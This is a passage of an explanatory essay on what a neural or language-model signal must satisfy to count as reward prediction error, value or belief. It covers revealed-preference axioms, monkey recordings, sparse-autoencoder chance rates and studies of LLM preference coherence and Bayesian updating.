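This step is much easier with a network than with a person. To collect about 45 wins from the lottery with a 0.25 chance of winning, Talmi and colleagues had to run that gamble 180 times. With a network, the experimenter can write the outcome into the prompt, so 45 rewordings of all eight cells take 360 prompts, compared with their 540 trials. Each prompt should start a new conversation, because if they shared one, a "25% chance" would win half the time and the model might discount the stated odds.

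The test should vary the wording of the prompt, because repeating the same prompt gives the same number every time. Each template should produce all eight cells, with only the odds and the outcome changed. The templates should differ in how they express the odds ("25%", "one in four"), which outcome they mention first and what the gamble is about.

Because the readings are exact, each template gives its own complete table, so the experimenter can test the templates separately and count how many pass. This helps with a problem in the 2010 scans, where pooled data could pass even if no individual's data did.

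### Three invented features

The table shows invented average readings for three features. The prediction-error feature is a direction, so its readings can be negative. The experimenter has set a margin of 0.3 for A3.

| Chance of winning | Outcome | Good news | Word surprise | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Win | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | Win | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.75 | Win | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
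| 1 | Win | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | Loss | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | Loss | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | Loss | 0.6 | 1.0 | −1.9 |
| 0.75 | Loss | 0.4 | 2.0 | −3.2 |

The good-news feature is higher for wins than for losses at all three uncertain lotteries, so it satisfies A1. It also satisfies A2, because its readings for both outcomes fall slightly as the odds improve. But it fails A3, because it reads 3.5 for a certain win and 0.9 for a certain loss, a difference far larger than the margin. Its correlation with the prediction-error feature across the eight rows is 0.87, so a researcher who relied on correlation could easily accept it as a prediction-error signal.

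The word-surprise feature measures how improbable the outcome word was, in bits (the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability). It is a natural rival in a network trained mainly to predict words. It fails A1 and A2, as surprise did in the earlier worked example.

The third feature passes all seven comparisons. Its readings fall in unequal steps, but the test concerns only their order. The readings for the two certain outcomes differ by 0.1, which is within the margin.

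### How many features pass by chance

Suppose a feature has nothing to do with reward, and its six responses to the uncertain outcomes are random and independent. Six different numbers have 720 possible orders, all equally likely. We can count how many of these orders place responses to wins above responses to losses, with both falling as the odds improve.

The largest response must be the win at 0.25 and the smallest the loss at 0.75. The order of the two remaining wins is fixed, as is the order of the two remaining losses. These wins and losses can interleave in six ways, one of which violates A1 by putting the loss at 0.5 above the win at 0.5. So 5 of the 720 possible orderings pass A1 and A2 in the expected direction, a chance of 1 in 144.

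A1 and A2 do not themselves require that direction. Either outcome may give the larger response, and the three lotteries may come in any of six orders, so 2 × 6 × 5 = 60 of the 720 orders, or 1 in 12, satisfy both conditions.

In a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units, we should therefore expect about 1,365 units to satisfy A1 and A2 by chance, about 114 of them in the expected direction. If responses are spread evenly over some range and the margin for A3 is a tenth of that range, 19% of random pairs will differ by less than the margin, so about 22 of the 114 will also pass A3. A researcher who searched all the units and published the best table would appear to have found a convincing prediction-error feature even if the network had none.

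Many units will be inactive on every prompt. These pass the test trivially, as an unplugged electrode would, so the experimenter must first keep only the units that respond to both the outcome and the odds.

The main safeguard is to search with one set of prompts and test with another. Of 16,384 random features, on average about 0.8 would satisfy A1 and A2 in the expected direction on two independent tables, and about 0.005 on three. But new prompts give an independent table only if they differ substantially from the old ones. A unit that passes because of how it responds to percentages near the word "wheel" will pass again on any other prompt about wheels. The held-out prompts should therefore have new settings, prizes and ways of expressing the odds.

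The experimenter must also correct for the number of features tested. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false pass by that number. To keep the chance of any false pass across the whole dictionary below 5%, each feature must reach a p-value of about 1 in 330,000. If only 114 shortlisted features go on to the held-out test, the threshold is about 1 in 2,300. A feature must pass on two new tables to meet this threshold, because the p-value is 1 in 144 for a pass on one table and 1 in 20,736 for a pass on two.

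Dean recommends comparing the results of utility tests with those of random choosers. The equivalent here is to compare the share of templates on which a feature passes with the share expected from a random feature. With 200 templates, a random feature would satisfy A1 and A2 in the expected direction on one or two.

### Why the true rate may be higher

These calculations assume that the six responses are independent, which is optimistic because many features respond to particular words. Suppose a feature's reading is one amount for the outcome word plus another for the stated odds. The outcome word then makes the same difference at any odds, and the odds make the same difference for either outcome, so the feature satisfies A1 and A2 whatever the amounts are. If the amounts are random, half of such features give a larger reading for wins, and one in six has the lotteries in the right order,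 so 1 in 12 passes in the expected direction, compared with 1 in 144 if the responses were independent.

A feature like this does not have to compare reward with expectation. It satisfies A3 only if changing the outcome from a loss to a win raises its activation by exactly as much as changing the chance of winning from 0 to 1 lowers it. A3 therefore matters more in a network than in most of the brain studies, which could rarely test it well.

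An untrained network can show how often such accidents happen. It has the same structure as the real model but random weights, so it responds to words without having learned anything about odds or prizes. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) used an untrained GPT model as a similar baseline when comparing language models with human brain activity. The fraction of the untrained network's features that pass the initial search is a better estimate of the chance rate than 1 in 144, and none of them should pass the held-out test.

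Han and colleagues' second control, a language model that had never trained in the maze, would also be useful here. Their axis tracked the maze's goals in the models trained in the maze but not in the control, so the prompt's wording alone did not produce the effect.

### A signal that should pass

The experimenter also needs a case where the right answer is known. A simple reinforcement-learning agent can provide one if its training program computes an explicit TD error. When a lottery pays out and no further reward follows, that error is the reward minus the agent's value for the lottery. The experimenter can record the error in each of the eight cells and analyse it like a feature. If the error fails the test, something is wrong with the protocol.

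The agent must learn the odds before the test. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a certain win worth 1, its value for the lottery is 0.65 after ten plays. The next win gives an error of 0.35, while a certain loss worth −1 gives an error of −0.35, so the signal fails A3. After 50 plays, the two errors are about 0.005 and −0.005. The agent's reward and value estimate are useful comparison signals because they should satisfy A1 and A2 but fail A3.

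Passing the test here validates only the analysis, because the TD error is a number in the training program and the agent's own network may contain nothing like it.

### Swapping the rewarded outcome

If blue always means a win, a feature that responds to the word "blue" could be mistaken for one that responds to winning. Talmi and colleagues avoided this by randomly assigning blue and yellow to wins and losses for each participant. When the prompt states which colour wins, an experimenter can swap the colours by changing one sentence. After the swap, the readings for wins and losses should stay nearly the same if the feature encodes prediction error, and change places if it responds to colour.

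If an outcome is a prize only because training made it rewarding, swapping the prizes requires training a second copy of the model. Han and colleagues trained models with the rewarded and punished emoji exchanged and found the same effects. The meaning of their direction seems fairly stable across copies, though in principle it could change. When they added the direction from a maze-trained model to the activations of a model that had not been trained on the maze, it had similar effects on expressed mood, confidence, backtracking and refusals.

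Most of the effects also remained when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example outputs. So an outcome may count as good for a model because the model has learned to aim for it, whether or not training ever rewarded it. Checking that the model chooses the prize is therefore worthwhile even when the experimenter knows exactly what the training rewarded.

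### Adding a third prize

With only two prizes, a feature that registers success and failure can be hard to distinguish from one that registers amounts of reward. A middle prize helps, because it should be good news in a bad lottery and bad news in a good one. Suppose that the prizes are worth 10, 0 and −10:

| Lottery | Chances of 10, 0 and −10 | Expected reward | Prediction error when the prize is 0 |
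|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | −4 |
| Even | 1/3 each | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | −4 | +4 |

The middle prize is equally likely in the good and bad lotteries, so it would be equally surprising in both, but the prediction error changes sign.

Caplin and Dean showed that with three prizes, the data can contain circles that do not violate A1 to A3. The design in the table avoids this because every uncertain lottery contains all three prizes. The responses therefore rank all three prizes within each of these lotteries and all of these lotteries for each prize, so any circle would violate A1 or A2.

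A third prize also makes a unit less likely to pass by chance. Nine random, independent responses satisfy A1 and A2 about once in 240 times, and in the expected direction about once in 8,640 times. In the dictionary of 16,384 units, about 68 would therefore pass by chance, about two of them in the expected direction, compared with 1,365 and 114 for two prizes. A feature that adds an amount for the outcome word to an amount for the odds would still satisfy A1 and A2, but a third certain prize adds another equality to the A3 test.

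In the emoji maze, the neutral receipt could serve as the middle prize. Han reports that the average activations after receipts lay between those after rulers and those after rolodexes, but that the three points formed a triangle more than a straight line. The neutral outcome must therefore differ from the other two in something besides how good or bad it is. If the experimenter measures only position along the axis, the receipt still falls in the middle, and the test would show whether that position rises when the model expected a rolodex and falls when it expected a ruler.

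## What would a signal have to satisfy to represent value?

Caplin and Dean's three conditions cannot test for value, because a signal that tracks value perfectly fails A3. A test for value has to start with the agent's choices, since these define what the agent values in this framework. If the choices contradict one another, no value function fits them, so there is no value for a signal to represent.

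### When choices fit a value function

Suppose a shopper has £2 a day to spend on fruit:

| Day | Apple | Banana | Pear | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | Apple |
| 2 | £3 | £2 | £1 | Banana |
| 3 | £1 | £3 | £2 | Pear |

On day 1 the shopper could have bought a banana but paid more for an apple, which reveals a preference for the apple. The choice on day 2 reveals a preference for the banana over the pear, and the choice on day 3 reveals a preference for the pear over the apple. Any two of these preferences are consistent, but all three together form a cycle.

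The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such circles. A shopper reveals a preference for purchase x over purchase y if they could have afforded y when they bought x, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. GARP then requires that y cost no more than x on the day the shopper bought y. Here a chain leads from the apple to the pear, but on day 3 the shopper paid £2 for a pear when an apple cost £1, which violates GARP.

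The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is all we need. A finite set of purchases satisfies it exactly when we can find a value U for each purchase, and a positive number λ for each day, such that for all days s and t

U(s) ≤ U(t) + λ(t) × (cost of purchase s at day t's prices − amount spent on day t)

Roughly, λ(t) is the value of an extra pound on day t. For the shopper, this requires

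U(banana) ≤ U(apple) − λ(1)

U(pear) ≤ U(banana) − λ(2)

U(apple) ≤ U(pear) − λ(3)

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≤ −λ(1) − λ(2) − λ(3), which is impossible because every λ is positive. Without day 3, suitable numbers exist, such as U(apple) = 1, U(banana) = 0 and both λs equal to 1. These numbers also define a value for every basket of a apples, b bananas and c pears, which is the smaller of 1 + (2a + b + 3c − 2) and 3a + 2b + c − 2.

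A function built this way always rises with the quantity of each good, and never gets steeper as quantities grow. So if any value function fits the purchases, one with this shape does too. (The theorem excludes functions such as a constant, which would fit any purchases.) The purchases therefore cannot show whether the true value function has this shape.

### Choices between gambles

Purchases like these give little more than a ranking. Gambles can also show how far apart the values are, if the choices satisfy four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s:

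- Completeness: for any A and B, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p between 0 and 1 at which B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to one with the same odds between B and C.

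An agent who satisfies all four axioms ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. This ranking determines the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021), in *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, tested the third axiom on four monkeys choosing between amounts of juice. A monkey that always chose the option with the larger possible amount, and considered the odds only to break ties, would violate it. It would prefer any chance of 0.5 ml, however small, to a certain 0.3 ml, so no probability of getting 0.5 ml would make it value the two options equally.

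As the chance of the best amount rose, all four monkeys switched from choosing the certain middle amount to choosing the gamble. They switched at a higher probability when the middle amount was larger. Their choices were also transitive on a majority of trials in all 141 combinations tested.

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, who recorded no neurons in this experiment, compared models of the choices made by two of the monkeys. Expected utility predicted the switching points with a typical error of 0.028 in one animal and 0.052 in the other. Predictions based on the average amount of juice had errors of 0.108 and 0.274. A model that also distorted the probabilities did slightly better than expected utility on three of four measures. The monkeys' choices therefore fit a numerical value, but perhaps not exactly expected utility.

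### What the signal must add

Once an agent's choices fit a value function, a signal represents value if it is larger for one option than for another exactly when the agent prefers the first. Two options that the agent finds equally good must give equal signals, even if they are very different kinds of reward. Adding or removing a third option must not change which of two options gives the larger signal. As with prediction errors, a signal that always ranks the options in reverse carries the same information.

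The table shows how some alternatives to value fail. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between 0.4 ml of apple juice and 0.2 ml of grape juice, and dislikes puffs of air.

| Option | Value | Salience | Amount of apple juice | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ml of apple juice | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 ml of grape juice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 ml of apple juice | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Puff of air | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

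A signal that encodes the amount of apple juice, or the total volume, differs between the first two rows, but a value signal should be the same in both. Salience, defined here as distance from neutral, matches value for every juice and differs from it only for the puff of air. An experiment therefore has to include something unpleasant to separate salience from value, and the juice experiments below did not.

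### Neurons that follow the value of juice

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. They used the choices to work out the drinks' relative values. If a monkey is indifferent between 3 ml of water and 1 ml of Kool-Aid, Kool-Aid is worth three times as much per millilitre. According to Dean, the value of the chosen drink on this common scale explained 86% of the variation in neural activity, more than the amount of juice did.

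Only some cells in the region are candidates for a general value signal. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of cells: those that encode the value of one particular good on offer, those that encode which juice the monkey chose, and those that encode the value of the chosen good. Only the last group follows value across kinds of reward. An offer's position on the screen seems to matter little. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports on 786 neurons whose responses typically did not depend on it.

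Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) ran a stricter test in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*. Each option was a bundle of two drinks in separate amounts. An indifference curve joins all the bundles that a monkey finds equally good. For instance, one monkey was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and 0.3 ml of blackcurrant with 0.3 ml of grape. A neuron that encodes value should respond equally to these two bundles, despite their different contents and volumes, but differently to a bundle on another curve.

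To count as a value neuron, a cell had to respond to both drinks, and its activity had to change steadily from one curve to the next without differing significantly along a curve. When the alternative was an empty bundle, 139 of 325 task-related neurons (43%) met these criteria. When neither bundle was empty, 152 of 391 (39%) did. Another 68 of the 325 failed because their activity also varied along the curves, and a separate set of 144 neurons followed only one of the two drinks.

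Chance cannot explain the result. A neuron could pass in any of four phases of the trial, but even with a 5% chance of passing through noise in each phase, only about 19% of neurons would pass in at least one. As with A3, though, the test can miss a small difference along a curve. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also estimated each neuron's own exchange rate between the drinks. On average it matched the monkeys' choices, but the correlation across neurons was only 0.37.

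They also tested the effect of the menu by removing one of three bundles. In 30 of 56 neurons, the monkey's favourite bundle gave the strongest response both before and after the removal. The response to the favourite stayed about the same in 16 of those 30 neurons and changed in the other 14.

The level of activity can shift much more when the range of offers changes. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation* explains that the slope of an offer-value cell's response is inversely proportional to the range of values available. Suppose a cell's response runs from zero to its maximum over that range. An offer worth 4 when the best offer is worth 5 then gives a larger signal (80% of the maximum) than an offer worth 6 when the best is worth 10 (60%). The monkeys' preferences did not change with the range, so something later in the circuit must correct for the change in slope. I would not conclude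 that these cells fail to encode value, but an experimenter can compare their responses only within one range of offers, or after rescaling them.

In *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options*, Seak, Volkmann and colleagues (2021) tested people with the bundle design, using milkshakes and a brain scanner, and report responses in the striatum, midbrain and orbitofrontal cortex. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments from 2020 in which electrical stimulation causally linked the orbitofrontal offer values to monkeys' choices.

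### Dopamine and utility measured from choices

The 2010 accumbens study defined reward by the brain signal itself, which left open whether this was reward in the ordinary sense. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz measured utility separately from two monkeys' choices, then compared it with dopamine responses (*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, 2014).

They assigned 0.1 ml of juice a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1, then looked for the guaranteed amount that a monkey valued as much as a 50/50 gamble between the two. On one day this was 0.76 ml, so its utility was 0.5. They repeated the procedure with 50/50 gambles between 0.1 and 0.76 ml and between 0.76 and 1.2 ml to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and so on. The resulting curve was steepest in the middle of the range, and it predicted how the monkeys valued 12 gambles that were not used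 to build it.

Stauffer and colleagues next recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received one of three even gambles, without choosing. In each, the better outcome was 0.15 ml above the average:

| Gamble | Better outcome | Slope of utility | Size of dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.4 ml | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.8 ml | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.2 ml | Shallow | 0.6 |

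The last column gives the difference from resting activity in standard deviations. If the neurons had encoded the error in millilitres, the three responses would have been equal. The neurons responded most where an extra 0.15 ml added the most utility.

Responses to cues gave similar evidence. A gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml has the same average as one between 0.5 and 0.8 ml, but the monkeys valued the riskier one more, and its cue produced the larger response. So the dopamine signal scales reward the same way the monkeys' choices do, as the choice-consistent version of the RPE representation requires. However, this was true only for good surprises. Responses to the worse outcomes did not vary significantly with utility across the neurons of either monkey, perhaps again because firing rates have little room to fall.

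### Do language models choose coherently?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the option labelled "A" would count as indifferent. They then fitted a utility model in which the probability of choosing x over y is

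Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² its variance, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 1, the model would choose x 76% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences. Random choices would give 25%, since two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three options are circular. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated utilities for lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared them with the average utility of the prizes. The gap shrank as models became more capable. When asked open questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

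Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that real values should extend to new cases. They took 100 of the same outcomes and used a language model to write versions of each in seven steps, adding more of whatever made the outcome worth choosing. When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they preferred the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared each version with 30 other outcomes, the win rate held steady or rose through all seven steps in only 59.5% of cases. A model could thus prefer A to B, and an improved A to A, yet prefer B to the improved A.

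The full-sized GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller Mini version, 41% to 54% without reasoning. Reasoning raised these scores to 59% and 74%.

These results are closer to those of Mazeika and colleagues than they look. Random triples from 500 outcomes mostly contain options far apart in value, whereas neighbouring steps are close together, and one small dip anywhere in the seven counts as a failure. A monotonic curve still fitted the win rates well, with an average R² of 0.93. I read this as evidence for a rough value ordering with errors between near neighbours, which falls well short of a coherent utility function.

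Context also affects these choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The order in which the models ranked 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. An outcome worth 10 units of another in one setting might be worth about 25, or 4, in the next.

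The rate at which monkeys trade one reward for another also drifts, and Pastor-Bernier and colleagues stopped using a day's recordings once a monkey had drunk enough for its preferences to change. A signal can still represent value when preferences are unstable, but it should change when the choices change.

Utilities fitted to a model's choices may also predict little about its other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since judges preferred their work 77% of the time when they were urged to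 try harder.

### Why coherent choices are not enough

Even perfectly coherent choices would show only that some value function fits them. We can calculate Afriat's numbers from the purchases without knowing anything about the shopper's mind. Economists therefore treat expected utility as an "as if" theory, as Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues note.

Dean gives satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, as an example of a different process that can lead to the same choices as maximizing utility. Suppose a shopper always checks the apples, then the bananas, then the pears, and takes the first fruit in stock. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 would fit every choice, but the shopper considers all three fruits good enough and has stored only the order in which to check them. A language model could likewise answer each question by comparing the two descriptions directly, without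 computing a number for either.

Evidence that the network stores a value has to come from inside it. Xu and colleagues' "value neurons" are not such evidence, because they concern the chance of solving a problem and not preferences between options. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. But the activations also describe the outcome. If they record that it involves saving lives, the probe can learn to score saving lives highly even if the network stores no value for it. Mazeika and colleagues tested transitivity and expected utility on the model's choices, and judged the internal signal by how well it predicted those choices.

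### A preference direction that moves with the choices

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations as it read each task on its own. On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with utility at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of the training, so the probe had not merely learned which topics each model liked.

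To check whether a description of the task would be enough, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what a passage is about. It predicted the utilities less well. The two probes also came apart when the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character:

| Average score of harmful tasks minus harmless ones | Usual assistant | Evil character |
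|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The tasks were the same in both columns, so a signal for their subject matter should not have changed sign. A signal for salience should not have changed sign either, if harmful requests stand out regardless of who reads them. An intervention by Gilg and colleagues gave further support. When they added the probe's direction to one task's activations in Gemma and subtracted it from the other's, the chance that the model chose the first task went from about 1% at one extreme of the intervention to 99% at the other.

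The same probe also separates true statements from false ones, so the direction may measure something broader than preference, such as how well a text suits the character the model is playing. The intervention worked best at layer 23, while the probe read preferences best at layer 32. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a related result in three model families, where the direction that best reveals a concept differs from the one that best changes the output.

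| Study | Tested on the choices | Tested on the internal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues | Transitivity and continuity | No recordings |
| Pastor-Bernier and colleagues | Exchange rates, smaller menus | Exchange rates, smaller menus |
| Stauffer and colleagues | Utility predicts new gambles | Responses follow differences in utility |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Transitivity, expected utility | Prediction of choices |
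| Gilg and colleagues | Fit of a utility model | Prediction on new topics, change with character, intervention |

A correlation of 0.87 leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, and some of that could depend on the kind of task. The probe might score every maths problem a little too high and still predict most choices. To detect this with the indifference-curve test, an experimenter could collect pairs of tasks from different topics that the model chooses equally often, and run an equivalence test on their scores. Measuring one task's score alongside different alternatives would test whether the score depends on the menu. Offering a gamble with an even chance of two tasks would test whether the gamble's score matches the position implied by the model's choices.

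## What would a signal have to satisfy to represent belief?

The expected utility of a gamble depends on how likely the agent thinks each prize is. That likelihood is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A signal that represents degrees of belief has to meet conditions on the agent's beliefs at any one time and on how those beliefs change.

At any one time, degrees of belief should follow the axioms of probability:

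- No statement has a probability below 0.
- A statement that must be true, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a probability of 1.
- If two statements can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

It follows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and that "A and B" is never more probable than A alone.

An agent's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it might hold next, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a patient has an infection, and a test is equally likely to raise this to 0.5 or lower it to 0.1. The average of 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.3, which matches her current belief. If she expected her belief to average 0.4 after the test, it should already be 0.4. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

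The conditions for belief involve adding and averaging, so the signal's scale matters, whereas Caplin and Dean's conditions for RPE concern only the order of the signals. Many probes first compute log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then convert them to a probability. The doctor's log-odds start at −0.85 and move to either 0 or −2.20, which average −1.10, so they fall on average even though her beliefs follow the rule exactly. An experimenter therefore has to decide how to convert a signal into probabilities before testing it, and the wrong conversion can make a true belief signal fail.

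### How far beliefs should move

A simple test of the updating rule is whether changes in belief average zero, but an agent whose errors cancel out would pass it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) derives another test that also needs only a record of the agent's beliefs. It measures movement as the squared change in belief, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the current belief. Uncertainty is therefore greatest when π is 0.5 and zero when π is 0 or 1.

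If the next belief is π′, then the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

which we can confirm by multiplying out both sides. The agent already knows π, so 2π − 1 is fixed, and the updating rule makes the average of π − π′ zero. The right side therefore averages zero, and the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up the steps gives the same result for a sequence of any length.

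Suppose a belief of 0.5 moves to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal chance. The movement is 0.3² = 0.09 either way. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.16.

This example can't fail the test, however, because 2π − 1 is zero at a belief of 0.5, so the two sides match whatever belief the agent moves to next. Augenblick and Rabin point out that an agent who always moved from 0.5 to 0.75 would break the updating rule and still pass. A better check uses two tosses of a fair coin and the belief that both will land heads, which starts at 0.25. The table compares correct beliefs with those of someone who overreacts to a first head.

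| Tosses | Correct beliefs | Movement | Overreacting beliefs | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.3125 | 0.25, 0.8, 1 | 0.3425 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.3125 | 0.25, 0.8, 0 | 0.9425 |
| Tails, then either | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.0625 |
| Average over the four sequences | | 0.1875 | | 0.3525 |

Everyone ends up certain, so the expected fall in uncertainty equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The correct beliefs move by this amount on average, and the overreacting ones move almost twice as much.

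Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% too much. They also tested an algorithm that estimates a baseball team's chance of winning during a game, and found that its estimates moved slightly too little. They could show this without knowing how the algorithm worked or what the correct estimates were.

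The test would suit a probe that reads a language model's belief after each sentence of a story, but noise in the readings would make a stable belief appear to keep changing. Random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each reading adds about 0.02 to the expected movement at every step and leaves the expected fall in uncertainty unchanged. Over 20 steps, the error adds about 0.4, while the total expected movement of a belief that follows the rule is at most 0.25.

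### Do language models update this way?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the updating rule on models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. Each model received a series of random outcomes, such as 50 zeros and ones, and continued it. The outcomes a model generates give it no new information, so on average they should not change its predictions.

When the data were zeros and ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian model as they generated 25 more outcomes, though GPT-4 mostly did not. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 outcomes. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning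 from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian.

The failures on long series are the weakest part of this evidence. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, as Falck and colleagues recognized. The failures on the bell-curve and patient data are stronger evidence because those series were short.

Their test also assumes that the model treats the order of outcomes as irrelevant. The updating rule applies to beliefs about one fixed event, such as the 60th outcome, but Falck and colleagues compared predictions for the next outcome with predictions for later ones, which must match only under this assumption. Order did not matter in their data, so a model that had learned this should have passed. But a model that wrongly predicted a trend could fail even if it followed the updating rule perfectly.

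The evidence since then is mixed. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) found no consistent evidence of coherent updating in practice, although it notes that transformers can learn to imitate an ideal Bayesian predictor in some controlled settings. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing it five independently generated answers at the start removed most of the drift.

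Kim and colleagues say that steady averages are necessary but not sufficient for the updating rule. Even a model that follows the full rule can be unreasonable. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, picks an answer at random according to its probabilities, and then becomes certain of that answer. Its belief in A becomes 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, so its average belief is still 0.6. The model follows the rule exactly, even though it became certain without any new evidence.

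*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a regression to detect a related fault, in which reasoning entrenches a model's existing beliefs. The regression predicts the change in belief from the initial belief, and its slope should be zero. If reasoning tends to move a belief of 0.7 to 0.8 and a belief of 0.3 to 0.2, the slope is 0.5.

### Looking for belief with the negation rule

All these tests use a model's outputs, which may differ from any belief inside it. A model trained to imitate people may repeat a common misconception even if its activations distinguish the misconception from the truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore used one consequence of the probability axioms to search the activations directly, without labels showing which statements were true.

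Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. It then trains a probe to give each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), while minimizing

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy that, so the second term encourages confidence by penalizing the probe unless one of the probabilities is near 0.

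Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, while the models' own answers, corrected for bias toward one answer, were right 67.2% of the time. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, wrong answers in the prompt lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the negation rule.

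Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Take a feature h that is 1 if the question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. The argument has three steps:

1. Define a probe by p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h.
2. The first term of the formula is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0.
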